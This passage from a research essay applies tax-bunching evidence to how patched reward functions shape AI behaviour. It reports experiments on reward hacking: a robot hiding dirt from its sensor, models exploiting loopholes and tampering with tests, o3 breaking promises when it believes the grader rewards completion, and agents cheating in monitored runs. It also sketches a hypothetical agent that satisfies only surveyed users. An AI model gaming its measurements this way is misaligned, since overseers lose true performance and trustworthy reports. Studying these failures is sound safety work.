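Japanese carmakers actually built heavier cars. In other cases, people and firms reach a threshold mostly by changing what they report. Danish employers report wages to the tax authority, so wage earners can evade almost nothing and their bunching is not false reporting. The self-employed report their own incomes, and evasion accounts for an estimated 40% of their much larger spike. Excluding evasion lowers their elasticity from 0.24 to 0.14. Even the lower figure may overstate the change in work, because the self-employed can also legally move income between years, and Chetty and colleagues had no data on hours worked.

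A Pakistani tax on companies provides an unusually clean test. Each company owed either 35% of its profits or 0.5% of its sales, whichever was higher. The two amounts were equal when profits were 1.43% of sales. In *Production vs Revenue Efficiency with Limited Tax Capacity*, Best, Brockmeyer and colleagues (2013) found a large spike in the number of companies at that point, with an excess mass of 4.44. In 2008, when the minimum tax was not in force, the excess mass was 0.02.

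Crossing this threshold barely changes a firm's incentive to produce more, but it greatly changes the incentive to exaggerate costs, because exaggerated costs reduce a tax on profits but not a tax on sales. Production alone could explain the spike only if output had an elasticity of about 133, which is absurd. If the spike instead reflects firms exaggerating their costs less when taxed on sales, it implies that evasion falls by about 67% of taxable profits. Allowing for an output elasticity as high as 5 lowers this estimate only to 64%.

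China's government offered large tax cuts to companies whose research spending exceeded a set share of sales, a kind of threshold known as a notch. *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) found that reported research spending rose substantially, but estimated that 24.2% of reported research spending was relabelled from other categories. These included administrative costs, according to a 2017 summary of the work by Chen and colleagues. Some of the increase was real, and the paper estimates that doubling research would raise productivity by 9%. In the paper's simulations, a notch works better than an ordinary tax credit when relabelling is common.

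The French case is less clear. The drop at 50 employees is smaller in payroll records than in tax filings, which would be consistent with some firms adjusting the number they reported. But the two sources count workers differently, and so do the laws. Garicano and colleagues get similar cost estimates from both sources because the downward shift among larger firms appears in both.

### Whether bunching reveals an elasticity

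The most serious technical objection is that it may be impossible to infer how responsive people are from the size of a spike. Blomquist, Newey and colleagues (2021) prove in *On Bunching and Identification of the Taxable Income Elasticity* that, without assumptions about how preferences vary, researchers cannot infer the elasticity from the bunching at a kink or notch, or even from the whole distribution of income.

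For example, everyone who would have had an income just above the kink at 50,000 has moved to it, so the data cannot show how many people would have been in that range. A spike of 1,700 people fits every row of this table.

| Elasticity | Highest income that moves to the kink | People per 1,000-wide band in that range | Highest income that would move if the upper rate were 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
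| 0.125 | 50,800 | 2,020 | 51,800 |
| 0.25 | 51,700 | 1,000 | 53,700 |
| 0.5 | 53,500 | 490 | 57,700 |

Fitting a smooth curve through the missing range means assuming that the middle row is right. That is often reasonable, but the data near the kink cannot confirm it. This matters to a planner because the three elasticities give very different predictions for a larger tax change, as the last column shows.

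Weaker assumptions can still give a useful range of elasticities. If the missing range would have contained between 800 and 1,250 people per band, the elasticity must be between 0.20 and 0.31. Blomquist and colleagues derive such bounds by assuming that the underlying distribution only rises or only falls across the kink, and apply them to Saez's data. They also consider comparing people who face different tax schedules, but this requires further assumptions. They warn that optimization errors make the problem harder.

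Two papers from 2026 continue the dispute. *Weak Identification in Bunching Designs* shows that assuming a smooth distribution is not enough to determine the elasticity at a kink of a given size, because a change in the elasticity and a change in the hidden distribution can cancel out exactly. It constructs confidence sets that allow for this ambiguity. But Dutz, Håvarstein and colleagues, who study a Norwegian kink for the self-employed and let elasticities vary between people, often get narrow bounds even under weak assumptions. The elasticities they find are small.

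Some questions do not require an elasticity. Moore proposes using the amount of bunching directly to predict how moving a tax bracket would affect revenue and welfare. The objection also does not cast doubt on the spikes themselves. If a spike moves with the threshold, or disappears when the government removes the rule, people or firms are responding to the threshold. A designer does need the elasticity to predict the response to a much larger penalty.

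### What stronger optimizers might do

Taxpayers bunch more when it is easier for them to respond. The self-employed bunch more than wage earners, people respond more where they know the rules, and Pakistani taxpayers left dominated ranges as they gained experience. An optimizer that paid full attention and could adjust easily would presumably settle at limits more reliably than these taxpayers did. The small spikes among wage earners are therefore weak evidence that a capable agent would avoid a limit.

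The estimated elasticities are much less transferable. They largely reflect how much people dislike extra work, and the ranking agent has no such dislike.

Bunching studies also cover only behavior near the threshold. Kleven and Waseem note that their method does not capture people who leave the formal economy or jump well into another bracket. For a capable agent, such distant moves may matter most. For example, when the ranking agent switched to the manipulative format, an economist looking for bunching would have seen the spike at 7 disappear but would not have learned what the agent was doing instead.

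Even an agent whose records show it at the limit may actually fall short of it. If the ranking agent could inflate recorded well-being as much as Chinese firms inflated their research spending, a recorded level of 7 would mean a real level of about 5.3. The Danish wage data suggest that reports from an independent party can prevent this, at least among people who have little influence over that party. None of these studies tests the harder case of an agent that could influence the source of the reports.

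## Whether trained AI systems behave as the models assume

Evidence about taxpayers and firms does not show how a trained AI system would respond to a limit. The models assume that a limit acts on the real attribute, that the system searches all its options, that it pursues its reward as written, and that a patch restricts only what it specifies. Recent experiments bear on all four assumptions, though most use simple simulations or fairly small language models.

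### A robot that hides dirt from its sensor

In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, Osei (2026) trained a simulated cleaning robot on a five-by-five grid with four items of dirt and one bin. The robot can carry one item at a time and can also cover dirt with a rug. Its reward comes from a sensor that counts cells that don't look dirty, so the reading rises by one whether the robot picks up an item or covers it. The true objective counts only items delivered to the bin.

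After training on the sensor alone, the robot covered two items and delivered none. Osei then subtracted 2 from the reward each time the robot covered dirt, and another 2 if it was still carrying an item when the episode ended. The retrained robot covered nothing and delivered two of the four items.

Let *proxy* be the rise in the sensor reading over an episode, *true* the number of deliveries, and *cost* the number of penalized events. Then

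proxy = true + cost.

Each item that stops looking dirty adds one to proxy. It also adds one to true if it is delivered, or one to cost if it is covered or still being carried at the end. These are the only possible outcomes, so proxy always equals true plus cost.

For the retrained robot, the equation is 3 = 2 + 1. The robot covered nothing, so the cost of 1 means that it picked up an item and never delivered it, although Osei describes the final policy as free of such behaviour. For the robot trained on the sensor alone, Osei reports 2 = 0 + 2. But its final reading of 23 is three above the starting count of 20, so that total seems to be missing one item.

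Discounting may explain why the robot leaves an item undelivered. Each step of delay reduces the weight of a reward or penalty by 5%, so a penalty of 2 that is at least 14 steps away counts for less than the immediate reward of 1 for picking up an item. The robot also has no clock, so it cannot tell when the episode is about to end.

The equation holds only because Osei listed every way to fool the sensor. If the robot could also push dirt behind a cupboard, and the penalty didn't mention cupboards, each item hidden there would add one to proxy and nothing to true or cost. Osei proposes a hard cap on cost, which would guarantee that the sensor's rise exceeds deliveries by at most the cap. That guarantee would also fail if the list were incomplete, and even with a complete list, a robot that did nothing would satisfy it.

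Developers of larger systems have no complete list of possible hacks. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training on software tasks in which a second model judged submissions that had passed the tests. Any submission the judge classified as a successful hack earned zero reward. If a judge catches 90% of hacks, a hack still earns a tenth of the full reward on average, which is more than an honest attempt earns on any task the model can solve honestly less than 10% of the time. Beam's developers also removed some opportunities to cheat, for example by running the tests in a separate environment and deleting files that could reveal the answer.

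Restrictions built into the environment can fail too. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) collect 26 cases of surprising behaviour, including some in which systems broke constraints their developers had thought unbreakable. They selected cases that were surprising, so the collection doesn't show how often systems break such constraints.

### How thoroughly training searches

Osei's robot can hide dirt with one action, but delivering it takes a series of actions that the robot rarely completes through random exploration. Half of each training batch therefore came from recorded demonstrations of cleaning without hiding dirt. In an earlier version, new experience gradually overwrote the demonstrations, and the robot's performance on the true objective fell back towards that of the robot trained without the penalty.

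The driving experiment by Girgis and colleagues tests search more clearly. The benchmark's score runs from 0 to 1 and is 0 if the car breaks any of four rules, such as staying in the drivable area. The researchers trained some models directly on this score and others on its components.

| Training objective | Score in ordinary scenes | Score in harder scenes |
|---|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 0.651 | 0.444 |
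| The score itself | 0.612 | 0.381 |
| Fixed weights, best of four versions | 0.623 | 0.385 |
| Learned multipliers, terms standardized separately | 0.774 | 0.516 |

An exact maximizer trained on the score could not do worse on its training scenes than the model it started from. The test used other scenes, so poor generalization may explain some of the fall. Girgis and colleagues attribute the fall to a single violation removing the whole learning signal, which leaves the model no way to distinguish a near miss from a disaster.

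Incomplete search can also make an agent too cautious. In a gridworld, Girgis and colleagues allowed an agent to step on lava and to run low on battery, each up to 1% of the time. When they combined the reward and costs before standardizing them, both rates fell almost to zero early in training and stayed there. When they standardized them separately, the rates rose towards the limits. So whether an agent settles at a limit, as the models predict, can depend on a detail of the training algorithm.

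A better optimizer may find more exploits as well as more honest solutions. In 2022, Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt reported that more capable agents often earned more proxy reward and less true reward than weaker ones, sometimes after an abrupt change in behaviour. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026), Liu, Mou and colleagues report a similar result for language models. They simulated 32 real regulations as they stood before legislators or regulators closed known loopholes. A model trained by reinforcement learning to get good outcomes under these rules rediscovered 61% of the loopholes without being asked to look for any. The same model found 43% when it was prompted repeatedly but not trained.

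Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that exploits also change in kind as capability grows. A weak model might pad its answers or flatter the user, while a stronger one might tamper with the tests that grade it.

### Correcting one bias in a reward model

Reward models often pick up irrelevant preferences, such as one for long answers. Developers can correct these biases one at a time, but training may then shift the model toward another bias. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reward Bias Substitution* by training a three-billion-parameter language model with a length penalty. They subtracted from the reward a weight times the number of tokens divided by 100, and trained four copies of the model at each weight.

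| Weight | Average length in tokens | Average stated confidence | Correct on open trivia questions | Correct on multiple-choice questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 204 | 0.80 | 56% | 61% |
| 4 | 188 | 0.82 | 52% | 61% |
| 8 | 170 | 0.84 | 41% | 62% |

Lamparth and colleagues conclude that the penalty redirected optimization from length to confidence. Hedging adds length, and reward models already tend to score it lower. But confidence rose only slightly. The gap between confidence and accuracy on the trivia questions grew by 19 percentage points, and 15 of those came from falling accuracy. The main damage therefore seems to be the loss of accuracy, which the penalty did not protect, more than a new bias toward confidence. The size of that loss is uncertain, since the 95% interval for accuracy at the highest penalty weight runs from 29% to 52%.

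Sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement with the user, did not change significantly. One might have expected it to rise because, in a separate analysis of 14,375 responses to people describing their own bad behaviour, Lamparth and colleagues found that responses endorsing the person were about 125 characters shorter than the others. Evidently, a correlation between two features isn't enough to predict that penalizing one will increase the other.

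Developers also cannot find out by testing the reward model on a fixed set of answers, because the trained model will write different ones. Lamparth and colleagues prove this with an example in which each answer has three normally distributed features, which could be length, confidence and quality. The reward model adds up all three, the true reward is quality alone, and the correction removes length.

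Training shifts each feature's average by that feature's covariance with the reward, divided by β, the strength of a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Removing length from the reward therefore changes average quality by −c/β, where c is the covariance between length and quality in the starting model's answers. Quality rises by 0.5/β if that model's longer answers tend to be worse (c = −0.5), and falls by the same amount if they tend to be better (c = 0.5). A benchmark based on a fixed set of answers and their scores is the same in both cases, so it cannot distinguish a correction that helps from one that does harm.

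Lamparth and colleagues recommend measuring several features in the trained model's own answers, along with true quality. None of the 30 published works they surveyed reports enough to rule out displacement. In five of them, true reward fell in at least one setting.

Other studies corrected several biases with little apparent harm. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) retrained reward models on examples covering length, jargon and vagueness together. The rate at which they favoured longer answers fell from 60.1% to 45.2%, compared with 33.7% for people. The rate for jargon fell from 47.5% to about 23%, and for vagueness from about 61% to 38.5%, while scores on a general benchmark fell by about 0.9%. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) reports a reward model less sensitive to both length and sycophantic phrasing. But both studies tested reward models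 on given answers, so a language model trained on their scores could still exploit some other feature.

In *One Bias After Another* (2026), Fein, Lamparth and colleagues found that correcting a reward model's bias can create the opposite bias. An older reward model favoured long answers, but several newer ones, trained on data meant to remove that preference, sometimes ranked a short wrong answer above a long correct one. The paper's own correction finds the direction in a reward model's internal activity that separates long answers from short ones, then subtracts it. Applying this method to length, hedging and answer position together reduced average accuracy on a standard benchmark only from 70.1% to 69.3%.

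They also used the corrected reward models to choose the best of 64 answers to mathematics questions, which is a mild form of optimization. Correcting for length raised accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%. Sycophancy was harder to remove, because reducing agreement with users who were wrong also reduced agreement with users who were right.

A constraint can protect the attribute most at risk. Girgis and colleagues trained models to write short solutions to mathematics problems, and required a minimum rate of correct answers. At seven billion parameters, their model averaged 257 tokens and got 88.7% right. A competing method that balanced the same goals without that requirement averaged 127 tokens and got 76.8% right.

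### Whether a trained model pursues its reward

Training reinforces behaviour that earned reward, but the trained agent may not pursue reward itself. In one example, an agent rewarded for collecting a coin learned to run to the right through each level instead. The reward function would not correctly predict the agent's behaviour once the coin was somewhere else.

A language model can also depart from the designer's intention by aiming at whatever it believes the grader will approve. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* by training two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards completing the task while the developer's leadership prefers honesty. In the other, these preferences are reversed. Stating the grader's preference in a prompt instead might have led the model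 to suspect a test. They then gave both copies a coding task that the model could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

| Version of OpenAI's o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

The later version's honesty depended almost entirely on the preferences it attributed to the grader. Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend in the model's coding style, which increasingly followed the grader's supposed preferences over those of users or developers. Training another model, gpt-oss-120b, to exploit rewards increased its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points. The o3 versions came from a training run aimed at capabilities, without safety training, so the released model may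 behave differently.

A model like this resembles the agent in the theorems in that it responds strongly to incentives, but it responds to the incentives it believes exist. Suppose the ranking agent learned to keep well-being at 7, then came to believe after deployment that the designer checked only the 10% of users who answer surveys. If it could treat users separately, it could keep those users at 7 and let everyone else fall to zero. Measured well-being would still be 7, but the true average would be 0.7.

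### Whether corrections extend beyond the penalized case

In the theorems, a patch changes only the terms it adds to the objective. A trained model, however, may generalize from a correction, as designers hope the robot will when they forbid it to break white vases. In the largest test so far, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) got encouraging results. They had AI agents develop training methods to reduce ten failures in small language models, including deception, sycophancy and reward hacking.

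For each failure, the agents tried to improve results on three to five benchmarks, and a method scored zero overall unless it improved results on all of them. The top-scoring method for each of the ten failures also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Selected methods worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and they reduced nearly all the failures in simulated conversations designed to provoke them. When Chen and colleagues used only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalize.

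Chen and colleagues also ran agents for a week on two larger models, scoring all ten failures together, and the agents reduced them together. This is evidence against displacement among those ten, but the problem could still have shifted to something outside the list. The agents were themselves optimizing a score, and they cheated in 2.4% of 1,601 monitored runs, for example by building training data to imitate a benchmark. The researchers detected and excluded those runs.

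Narrower patches did much worse when Liu and colleagues tested them in simulated regulations. Each time the model exploited a loophole, they added a written rule against that strategy, and any later strategy that broke the rule received no reward. The model kept finding new loopholes, which became subtler as the list of rules grew. Larger penalties slowed this search but did not stop it. Many rules written by language models blocked one version of a loophole but not the mechanism behind it.

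This is close to the cycle that Yudkowsky described, but the experiment may exaggerate how quickly it repeats. Training gave extra reward for beating the best score so far, which encouraged the model to keep looking for something new. A language model also simulated the consequences of each strategy.

The two sets of results are compatible, because the breadth of a correction seems to matter more than the number of corrections. Chen and colleagues' benchmarks tested each failure in several ways, so a method could succeed only by changing the behaviour common to all the tests. Liu and colleagues instead banned particular strategies in words.

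In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) try to correct the cause more directly. They estimate the objective a trained model appears to be pursuing, break it into features, and penalize or remove those that are unusually active in known examples of exploitation. They report less exploitation, with capabilities within 3% of the original model's. But the method relies on those examples, so it offers no obvious protection against kinds of exploitation that nobody has noticed.

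Reward-seeking may also limit how well a correction generalizes. Højmark and colleagues suggest that training against a bad behaviour could teach the model only that graders punish that behaviour in certain settings. They cite preliminary evidence that safety training generalized less well when a model was more aware of its graders. Good results on held-out benchmarks would not rule this out, because benchmarks also look graded.

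### What each failure means for patching

None of the four assumptions holds in general, but not every failure is bad news for patching.

| Assumption | How well it holds | Effect on the case for patching |
|---|---|---|
| A limit acts on the real attribute | Fails if the agent can fool the measurement | Worse, since the patch appears to work |
| The agent searches completely | Fails in most of these experiments | Better if the agent misses exploits, worse if it misses the compliant behaviour |
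| The agent pursues the reward as written | Fails for learned habits and for models that follow their beliefs about the grader | Better if good habits outlast the penalty, worse if compliance depends on expecting a check |
| A patch restricts only what it names | Roughly holds for bans on single strategies, but fails for some broader corrections | Better, since protection extends to untested cases |

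The benefits of incomplete search may be temporary. A stronger model can find exploits that an earlier one missed, and the o3 results suggest that further training can make good behaviour depend more on the grader. A patch's success on one model is therefore weak evidence that it will work on the model's successor, even if the objective and the patch stay the same.
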